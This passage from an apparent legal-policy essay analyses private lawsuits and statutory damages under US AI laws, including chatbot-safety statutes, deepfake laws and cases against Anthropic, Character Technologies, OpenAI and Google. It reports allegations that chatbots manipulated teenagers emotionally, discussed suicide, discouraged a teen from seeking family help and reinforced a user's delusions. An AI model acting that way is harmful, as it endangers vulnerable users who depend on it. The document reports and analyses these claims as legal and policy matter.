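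Oregon's definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never starts an emotional conversation might fall outside this definition. But Oregon's duties to minors are broader, because they apply when an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, for example, pretending to be lonely when the user tries to leave.

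That wording makes violations harder to count. Because the duty is to take measures, a company that took none may have violated it only once, however many pleading messages its chatbot sent. If the company took good measures, there may be no violation at all, even if some messages got through.

Oregon's law passed almost as quietly as BIPA. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly testified against it, and Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* lists the votes as 26 to 1 and 52 to 0. As with BIPA, judges may find little evidence of what legislators meant.

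Washington's duties resemble Oregon's, but its remedy is much weaker. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington Legislature, 2026) makes a breach a violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets a person sue only if "injured in his or her business or property." In April 2026, the state's Supreme Court said in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC* (Gordon McCloud, 2026) that only economic losses count, which excludes personal injury and mental distress.

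A Washington teenager driven to self-harm therefore cannot recover damages for the suffering under this law, although a negligence claim remains possible. A user who paid $20 a month for a year could claim $240. A court can triple the damages, up to a limit of $25,000 according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. That would bring this user's award to $720, less than Oregon's $1,000 for a single violation. The remedy fits oddly with a law whose findings are about emotional dependency, self-harm and "psychological safety".

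Washington's terms may also be hard to apply. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objects that phrases such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" are undefined and will lead to litigation over tone and intent. The objection is reasonable, but Washington users will rarely have enough money at stake to justify suing, so the attorney general may have to bring the cases that define those phrases.

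New Hampshire's HB 143, in force since January 2026, forbids a narrower range of conduct. It applies when a chatbot encourages a child to engage in sexual conduct, use drugs, harm themselves or commit violence, and it allows both private suits and state enforcement. Courts would have to decide when a reply amounts to encouragement, and what a company has to know about a reply that no employee wrote or read.

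### California replaces part of its own law

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what *A Victory for Children*, by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, calls "coaching by ChatGPT". The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), replaces SB 243's three duties to known minors with many more. By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, including simulated romance, claims to be conscious, and flattery "disproportionate to the context".

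But families no longer get a fixed sum for a breach of the duties owed specifically to children. They can recover actual damages and legal fees, and obtain a court order. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". They can sue over five groups of duties, such as crisis response and default settings, but not over a missing risk assessment or the sale of a child's data. The law also bars private suits under the Unfair Competition Law based on a breach.

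Prosecutors can instead seek the fixed sums, which are up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left out the crisis protocol and 1,000 children used its chatbot, a prosecutor could seek up to $5 million without proving that any child was hurt, while the children's families would each have to prove harm.

If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, and those records can be useful evidence for families.

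The change could cause confusion in two ways. SB 243's remaining duties, including the self-harm protocol, still carry the $1,000 in damages, so one dangerous conversation with a child could lead to claims under both laws. The dates also appear to leave a gap. California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January, which would end the old duties to known minors six months before most of the new ones begin.

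Legislators dropped stronger private remedies from SB 1119 as it advanced. The July version would have let families seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). Other California laws also limited private enforcement that year. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), the governor signed one bill that ends a common type of private suit over website tracking, including some pending claims, and another, enforceable only by public officials, on online features that harm children.

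Bills elsewhere have proposed larger private awards. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) describes a Florida bill that would let minors and their guardians sue over companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation, and a New York bill on personalised pricing that would set a minimum award of $5,000. Both were still proposals when the article appeared in January 2026.

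### Deepfake laws with fixed sums

Laws on sexual deepfakes allow much larger awards. In California, the person depicted can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving a loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Since 2026 the law has also covered companies that knowingly help make or spread the images. Courts must choose a figure within a wide range, with little more guidance than Illinois judges have under BIPA.

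Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over intimate images shared without their consent and recover $150,000 in place of actual damages. It is unclear whether the law covers AI-generated images, since the body shown may not be the victim's. The DEFIANCE Act would expressly cover "digital forgeries" and allow victims to recover the same $150,000, or $250,000 where the conduct is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House did not. The Senate passed another in January 2026, which also needed a House vote to become law. Alston & Bird's June review lists only the Take It Down Act as federal legislation on deepfakes. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it does not give victims a right to sue.

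Large damages are of little use if the plaintiff cannot find the defendant. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude images from ordinary photos. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and one of her lawyers' first problems was delivering the complaint to the people who ran it.

Older "right of publicity" laws, which let people control commercial use of their identity, usually cover non-sexual uses of a person's voice or likeness. Illinois extended its law to digital replicas in 2025, and California has passed a similar extension. Both laws already had minimum awards ($1,000 in Illinois and $750 in California), so legislators could cover AI copies without designing a new remedy.

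### Laws that leave enforcement to officials

Most broad AI laws give individuals no right to sue. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Penalties range from $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one.

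Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law of its kind, also barred private suits, but it never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law that begins on 1 January 2027. According to a summary by Alston & Bird, the new law requires companies to disclose that they use automated systems in important decisions such as hiring, tell people within 30 days if such a system contributed to an adverse decision, and let them appeal to a human where that is "commercially reasonable". A court could easily check most of this, such as whether a rejected applicant received the notice within 30 days. "Commercially reasonable" is much vaguer, and a small employer and a large one could reasonably interpret it differently.

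California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Leaving enforcement to officials makes sense because a missing safety plan has no particular victim. In California, however, employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting certain dangers.

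A law without a private right of action may still lead to private suits. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* explains that plaintiffs can argue that a violation of New York's AI companion law is also a "deceptive" practice under the state's general consumer statute. Similar arguments based on other laws have had mixed success. Maine's chatbot law makes the argument easier because it calls a breach an unfair trade practice and doesn't specify who may sue.

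But such plaintiffs cannot collect the penalties reserved for the attorney general, and they may struggle to prove a loss. In a 2016 case over fake discounts at the department store Kohl's, a federal judge in California found no workable way to calculate what the customers were owed, and ruled for the store. Someone who used a free chatbot without seeing the required notice could have the same problem.

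### The reasons legislators gave

Legislators explained the dangers of chatbots much more fully than their choice of remedy. In its findings, Washington's legislature warned that chatbots can imitate empathy and intimacy, but did not explain why an injured user should recover only economic losses. Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) presents SB 243 and related bills as protecting children while encouraging innovation. The text of SB 243 does not explain the $1,000 figure, which matches BIPA's lower sum.

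According to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*, California legislators weakened SB 243 so much that Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups withdrew their support. The groups backed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, but Newsom vetoed it. In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure, then dropped it after other campaigners objected.

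Adam's Law grew out of that proposal. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version as too prescriptive, while some supporters wanted it to be stronger. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of its authors, said they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders". The final text adds duties for companies and narrows private claims, which looks like a compromise between those groups, although its authors did not describe it that way.

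Opponents of private suits have been more explicit about enforcement. Vermont's governor vetoed a data privacy bill in 2024 partly because its limited right to sue would make the state "more hostile than any other state to many businesses".

### What federal pre-emption would do to private suits

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold federal funds from states that pass them.

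An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so private plaintiffs can keep suing. Alston & Bird add that the order makes an exception for child safety. Adam's Law fits that exception well. Oregon's law and SB 243 also protect adults, so the exception may cover only some of the duties they impose.

Congress could pass a statute ending private claims, and its wording would determine which ones. If it barred states from enforcing laws specifically about AI, plaintiffs could no longer claim the $1,000 under SB 243, but a bereaved family could still sue for negligence. If it barred any state "requirement" on AI safety, it might end negligence claims too. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a similar word in a federal law on medical devices barred injured patients from suing under state common law over devices that regulators had approved.

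Private enforcement also makes a state law harder to block in advance. A company that wants to stop a law before it takes effect normally sues the official who would enforce it. But Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that Oregon's attorney general has no power to enforce SB 1546. In 2021 the US Supreme Court dismissed most of a challenge to a Texas abortion law enforced through private suits, because most of the officials sued had no role in enforcement. Chatbot companies in Oregon may have to wait until a user sues them and raise pre-emption as a defence. The federal task force could try suing the state itself, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether that works against a law enforced only by private citizens.

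### The argument over private enforcement

Supporters of private suits usually argue first that attorneys general have the resources to pursue only a few cases. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to leading AI developers about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions, but a letter takes much less work than a lawsuit. Baker Botts, a law firm that advises companies, counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026. It thinks the right to sue changes a company's calculation from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay".

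Private suits also do not depend on who holds office. The political scientist Sean Farhang argued in *The Litigation State* (2010) that Congress tends to let private parties enforce a law when it distrusts the president who would otherwise control enforcement. His best-known example is the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Liberals wanted a strong agency to stop job discrimination, but Republicans whose votes they needed insisted on private lawsuits instead. Those suits later became the main way of enforcing the law, whichever party held the White House. The December 2025 order gives this argument some force for AI, because a threat to withhold federal funds may influence a state's attorney general but not an injured user.

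The law professor Lauren Henry Scholz argued in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) that a right to sue also recognises the person whose privacy was invaded as someone with a claim of their own, which a fine paid to the state does not. Her argument applies well to sexual deepfakes and chatbots that manipulate a teenager, but less well to a failure to file an annual report.

Goldberg and Hansen make the fullest case for leaving enforcement to the state in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies. They argue that an AI error may be the fault of the developer, the deployer or the user, and that a public investigator can find out which before deciding on a penalty. In their view, a private lawyer paid from the proceeds has reason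 to sue before finding out, and to choose whichever violation is easiest to count many times. They cite a federal law that allows damages of up to $1,500 per unwanted call or text. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before.

Some of Goldberg and Hansen's evidence is weaker than it looks. They contrast Harger's average BIPA payment of $506 with the lawyers' $11.5 million, but the lawyers represented thousands of people. If they took a third of the fund, their clients shared about $23 million. Goldberg and Hansen also describe a woman who filed more than 600 suits against hotels under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under that part of the act, so her suits are evidence about legal fees and pressure to settle, not about statutory damages. Their claim that AI bills with private rights of action "have failed"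 was out of date by October 2025, when California enacted SB 243.

Their best argument is about mistakes that a company can correct. California's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75 percent of the companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law had then complied. When a chatbot lacks the required AI disclosure, a warning letter is cheaper than a class action and probably faster. But a letter does little for a teenager who has already been hurt, and a company that expects a penalty-free warning has less reason to comply before it arrives.

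Goldberg and Hansen accept private suits for actual injuries under existing law and object mainly to suits by people who were not harmed. SB 243 and Oregon's law already require an injury, and Adam's Law requires one without offering a fixed sum. All three are therefore much closer to Goldberg and Hansen's position than BIPA is.

The injury requirement reduces the risk of abusive suits, but it also limits private enforcement before anyone is hurt. In California and Washington, public officials can act in many of those cases. In Oregon, if a chatbot company never publishes its self-harm protocol and no user can show a resulting injury, perhaps nobody can sue it under SB 1546.

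## AI lawsuits that ended before a court ruled on the duty

Biometric law might be a special case. Legislators wrote BIPA with fingerprint payments in mind, so confusion over face software was likely regardless of how the lawsuits ended. AI cases under other laws offer a partial check on whether the same problem arises elsewhere. The closest parallel is a copyright suit against Anthropic, because copyright law also has statutory damages. Suits over deaths linked to chatbots have no damages amount fixed by statute. California's wiretap law does set an amount, and several judges have interpreted one of its main terms in AI cases.

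| Case and claim | Exposure | Main ruling | Outcome | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic: copying pirated books | $750 to $150,000 per book in most cases | Training was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not (2025) | $1.5 billion settlement | Pirated copies used only for training; chatbot output |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies: a teenager's death | No fixed sum | Most claims could proceed (2025) | Confidential settlement | Whether chatbot output is protected speech; what care requires |
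| Raine v. OpenAI: a teenager's death | No fixed sum | None known on the duty | No verdict or settlement known | What care requires; cause of death |
| Ambriz v. Google: AI listening to customer calls | $5,000 per violation | A supplier able to use the calls for itself can be liable (2025) | No appeals ruling known | Whether ability alone is enough |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, set out to build a library of "all the books in the world". In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It trained AI models on selections from both sources. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024.

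Copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, writing for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), separated Anthropic's copying into three uses:

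- Training on the books was fair use. The models learned from the text in order to write something new, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic destroyed.
- Keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought them, and it kept even the ones it had decided never to train on.

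Alsup did not decide whether a company could lawfully download a pirated book, train on it and delete it immediately. He doubted it, but Anthropic had kept its copies, so he did not need to rule on the question. He also wrote that authors whose books appeared in Claude's replies "would have a different case". He ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages.

A copyright owner receives one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it, which avoids the problem BIPA had with counting repeated scans. This matters for AI because Anthropic said it would be impractical to estimate how often it had copied each book during training. Copyright registrations also help identify the works and their owners. The amount per work is much less certain than under BIPA, though. It is normally between $750 and $30,000, but can fall to $200 for an innocent infringer or rise to $150,000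 for a wilful one.

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class covering two of the pirate collections. He rejected the argument that enormous damages should rule out a class action, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). Seven million books at $150,000 each would come to just over $1 trillion. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* noted that due process would almost certainly keep an award well below that.

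The class covered far fewer than seven million books because it included only those with a timely copyright registration and a standard book number. The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at $750 per work, or about $72 billion at $150,000 per work.

### Why no appeals court ruled

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. A company has 14 days to make such a request, the appeals court can refuse it, and the case continues in the meantime unless a judge pauses it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright cases, reported that the trial was due to start on 1 December, with damages as the main issue.

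Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit that class certification put it under "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Law360 reported that Anthropic also said it might be unable to post an appeal bond, the security a losing defendant usually has to provide to delay payment while it appeals. A large enough award could therefore have ruined Anthropic before a higher court decided whether the award was correct.

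Authors Alliance (2025), a group that supports wide access to books, urged the Ninth Circuit to hear Anthropic's appeal. It argued that the class included authors who approve of AI training, and that a settlement would not adequately answer important questions about AI and authors' rights. The parties agreed on settlement terms later that month, after they had finished their written arguments on Anthropic's request to appeal but before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to hear it.

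The settlement also ended the authors' chance to appeal. The court had decided against them on training, and after a final judgment they could have asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision. Each side therefore gave up an appeal that might have set a precedent.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before fees and costs, and destroys the pirated files. The copyright owners give up their claims over past copying and training. They keep any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

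Some authors objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allowed up to $150,000. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, replied that a multi-billion-dollar verdict would also be risky for the class, since a higher court might find it unconstitutional. She cited the decision approving Facebook's biometric settlement. Very large statutory damages can therefore give plaintiffs as well as defendants a reason to settle, because plaintiffs may doubt they could keep the award. Another objector wanted the judge to order a trial, but she held that some members' preference for one was no reason to reject the settlement.

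Facebook and Anthropic each paid about 2 percent of the maximum they faced, but Anthropic paid four times copyright law's usual minimum of $750, whereas Facebook paid 9 percent of BIPA's lower sum. A likely reason for the difference is that Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's main defence of the pirated library, while no court had decided whether Facebook's photo tagging broke the law.

Bartz therefore gave other companies more guidance than Facebook's case did. Developers can see from Alsup's reasoning that buying and scanning a book is much safer than downloading a pirated copy, although his opinion does not bind any other judge.

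Owners had claimed 91 percent of the listed books by April 2026, whereas Harger found that a claims rate of about 9 percent was typical of BIPA consumer cases. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes three appeals filed in August. Law firms outside the lead team filed two of them over fees, and a class member filed the third, objecting to the payments and to the exclusion of unregistered books. None appears likely to produce a ruling on fair use.

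About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the class have sued Anthropic separately, and their cases are more likely to produce a ruling on the duty. The valid and timely opt-outs covered 1,802 works, for which statutory damages would total at most about $270 million. Anthropic could survive losing that much, so it may be more willing to let a court decide these cases.

### What other copyright cases have decided

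Other copyright owners have continued to sue AI companies over the questions that Bartz left open. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court disagreed with much of it in Kadrey v. Meta. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had compared that complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

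Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", as Landen Stafford, a copyright specialist at Ohio State University, points out. According to law professor Jorge Contreras's summary of the cases (2026), there was no interlocutory appeal of the fair use ruling, and a trial was scheduled on other issues.

The Third Circuit issued the first appeals ruling on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had built an AI search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters' service, Westlaw. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The trial judge found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence.

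The Third Circuit agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner.

Her ruling may not decide cases about chatbots. ROSS's program found existing passages rather than writing new text, and a chatbot does not replace one particular novel the way ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning soon. A chatbot sold for legal research or news summaries might be more comparable to ROSS's program.

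Thomson Reuters v. ROSS reached the Third Circuit because both parties asked the trial judge to send two questions there before trial. Even so, it took about six years from the first filing. ROSS had already closed, so a large award threatened it less than it threatened Anthropic.

Several pending cases could answer what Bartz did not:

- **Pirated sources.** In the combined cases against OpenAI in New York, the parties were still arguing about fair use in late October 2026. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, urged the judge there to weigh the knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use.
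- **Output.** Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.
- **Missing credit.** Programmers say that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced their code without the required attribution. ZwillGen reports that the Ninth Circuit is considering an interlocutory appeal on how similar the copies must be. The law they rely on has its own fixed damages, of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

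As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether training a chatbot on copyrighted work is fair use. Authors Alliance was right that Anthropic would settle, but its fear that courts would never resolve the questions looks too pessimistic.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, that October. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology. She mainly claimed that the defendants had been negligent and that the app was a defective product.

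Because no statute fixed the damages, a jury would have had to put a value on the family's loss, and might have added punitive damages. The defendants could estimate the range from other cases involving deaths, but could not calculate the total by multiplying the number of violations by a set sum.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. The company had argued that the US Constitution protects its users' right to receive a chatbot's words, as it protects people who read books or play video games. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

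Conway also had to decide whether an app can be a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars, and judges have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. She ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. On negligence, she thought it plausible that the company owed its users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

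This line is sensible but will be hard to apply. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it loves them and begs them to stay. These messages look like expression, but no employee wrote them, and the company may have designed the character to keep users talking. A trial and then an appeal might have settled which side of the line such messages fall on, and whether a crisis hotline and a warning would have been enough care.

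In January 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. Garcia's case had been due to go to trial in November 2026. Character Technologies had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

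Other companies learned less from this settlement than from Facebook's or Anthropic's because they do not even know how much was paid. They can still read Conway's opinion, and other families can cite it, but it only allowed the claims to continue.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California state court in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. They said ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from turning to his family. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

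OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide long before he used the chatbot, that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If a jury agreed that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, OpenAI could win without anyone deciding whether it had designed ChatGPT carefully, so even a trial may leave the duty unclear.

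None of these cases appears to have produced a verdict or an appeals ruling by early December 2026. By then, California's legislators had passed Adam's Law, with its specific duties towards children, about a year after Adam's parents sued. But most of that law is not yet in force, and it does not settle what OpenAI owed Adam under the older law of negligence.

### AI that listens to calls and meetings

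California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, forbids listening in on a call unless everyone on it consents. This ban does not apply to the parties to the call. When a business uses AI to transcribe or answer its calls, the main dispute is therefore whether the software's supplier counts as part of the business or as an outsider.

Judges often contrast a man recording his own call on a tape recorder, which does not bring in an outsider, with a man asking a friend to listen on another extension, which does. AI software is hard to place because it works for the business, like the recorder, but its supplier may also learn from the call, like the friend.

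Ambriz v. Google concerned customer service calls to companies such as Verizon and Hulu. Google's software transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. Under the "capability" test she applied, a supplier is an outsider if it can use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. The callers did not have to allege that Google had done so.

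Other judges require actual use. In Graham v. Noom (2021), a federal judge compared a supplier that only recorded and analysed website visits for its client to a tape recorder. The table shows where the tests differ.

| What the supplier does with the calls | Capability test | Actual-use test |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them but cannot use them itself | Part of the business | Part of the business |
| Could use them but does not | Outsider | Part of the business |
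| Trains its own models on them | Outsider | Outsider |

In the winter of 2022 to 2023, two judges of the same federal court reached opposite results about ActiveProspect, a website-recording supplier, within about two weeks of each other. Judge Alsup sided with the supplier.

The best argument for the capability test is that the statute separately forbids reading a message in transit and using what one learns from it. If a person had to use the message to break the first rule, the second would add little. Callers also cannot know what a supplier does with their calls. But a cloud company can technically use almost anything on its servers, so the test could treat most ordinary business software as a wiretap. The statute also carries criminal penalties, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

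In some cases the choice of test matters little. In Taylor v. ConverseNow, a caller alleged that a supplier of AI that takes restaurant orders used calls to improve its own system. The judge distinguished between data a supplier uses only to serve the customer and data it also uses for its own commercial purposes, according to WilmerHale's *Year in Review*. But allegations of AI training must still be specific. In Rodriguez v. ByteDance, another judge dismissed wiretap claims because the suggestion that the company had trained AI on personal data was too speculative.

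Federal wiretap law can lead to a different answer than California law. In the dental-office case, the court reasoned that a company that trains its own model on calls keeps them inside the business, unlike one that sells them for targeted advertising. A call that is lawful under federal law could still cost a supplier $5,000 in California.

These rulings have made the disagreement clear without resolving it. The Ninth Circuit could have chosen a test in Gutierrez v. Converse (2025), a case about the shoe company's website chat. It ruled for Converse because the customer had no evidence that the chat supplier had read her messages in transit, so it did not need to choose. Neither that court nor the California Supreme Court appears to have chosen a test since.

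Businesses can avoid most of the uncertainty by telling callers about the AI supplier and asking for consent. This is harder in a video meeting, where one person's software may record everyone. An August 2025 suit accuses Otter.ai, which makes a note-taking tool for meetings, of recording people without Otter accounts and using their words for AI training. A court might have to decide whether the tool is part of the host's side of the conversation or a separate listener.

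### Whether fixed damages cause early settlements

Anthropic settled about a year after the authors sued, and Character Technologies settled about 15 months after Garcia sued. Both companies had lost an important ruling, and neither had faced a jury or an appeals court. Only Anthropic faced statutory damages, so they cannot be the only cause of early settlements. Character Technologies had other reasons to settle. Jurors would probably have sympathised with a bereaved mother, a trial could have made internal documents public, and a defeat would have encouraged more families to sue.

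Fixed damages do not always lead to an early settlement either. Thomson Reuters, the music publishers and the newspapers suing OpenAI can all seek them under copyright law, and all have kept litigating. These plaintiffs sell or license large collections of material, so a favorable precedent would help them in later deals, and they are more willing to pay for a ruling than an author with two pirated books would be.

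Anthropic's position was unusual because it faced a certified class, a trial within months and a possible award so large that it might not have survived long enough to appeal. Meta's fair use ruling came in a case without a certified class. These cases suggest that statutory damages push a company to settle mainly when a class action multiplies them. But a few prominent cases, some with secret settlement terms, cannot show how often statutory damages prevent a ruling, or whether Character Technologies would have settled its chatbot cases sooner if it had faced them.

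Oregon and Washington may soon provide a better comparison. Their chatbot laws impose similar duties from January 2027, but only Oregon's sets a fixed sum for damages. If users sue in both states, researchers could compare how many cases settle before a judge interprets the law. They would have to allow for Washington's requirement that users show an economic loss.

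## Ways to make private lawsuits produce clear duties

Legislators can keep the private right to sue and still change how a law defines its terms, how soon an appeals court interprets them, how much money depends on that interpretation, and what the parties must disclose if they settle. Congress and the states have tried most of these changes, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Definitions that name a mechanism or an effect

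The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) has a remedy much like BIPA's. People who receive certain unwanted calls can sue for $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Unlike BIPA, the TCPA also has detailed rules written by an agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

The TCPA restricts calls made with an autodialer, which it defines as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Telemarketers used such machines when the law was passed in 1991. Companies later switched to calling stored lists of customers, and judges disagreed about whether the definition covered software that dialed from such lists. Noah Duguid sued Facebook over texts warning him about attempts to log in to an account he did not have. In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled for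 Facebook, holding that an autodialer has to use a random or sequential number generator.

That gave companies a clear rule, but it came 30 years after the law passed and was narrow. It usually doesn't cover companies that text people from a stored list. Plaintiffs continued to sue under other parts of the act. Goldberg and Hansen cite 507 TCPA class actions in the first quarter of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

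The act also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that this covers AI-generated voices, even when a live employee controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that such calls remain legal if the caller follows the rules. The word "artificial" describes what a person hears, not how a machine produces it, so it fits today's cloned voices well even though legislators in 1991 could not have had them in mind.

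The term "telephone call" has been harder to apply. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services that people cannot sue over marketing texts under the act's do-not-call provision. The plaintiffs said Blackstone kept texting them ads for home sleep tests after they replied "STOP". The court reasoned that in 1991 a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sound, according to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had decided in January that texts are calls. Indiana and Wisconsin avoid the problem by naming text messages in their own telemarketing laws.

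For AI, it is therefore usually safer to define a duty by what happens to a person, such as hearing a synthetic voice, than by how the software works. Such definitions still leave borderline cases, such as a program that only softens a speaker's accent. Some effects are too contested to define this way. Curl and Rozenshtein note that "misleading" is hard to define objectively and without political bias.

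### An agency that keeps the definitions current

An agency can decide borderline cases faster than a court. Until 2025, the FCC's answers had unusual force because seven federal appeals courts had held that trial judges must follow its interpretations of the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025).

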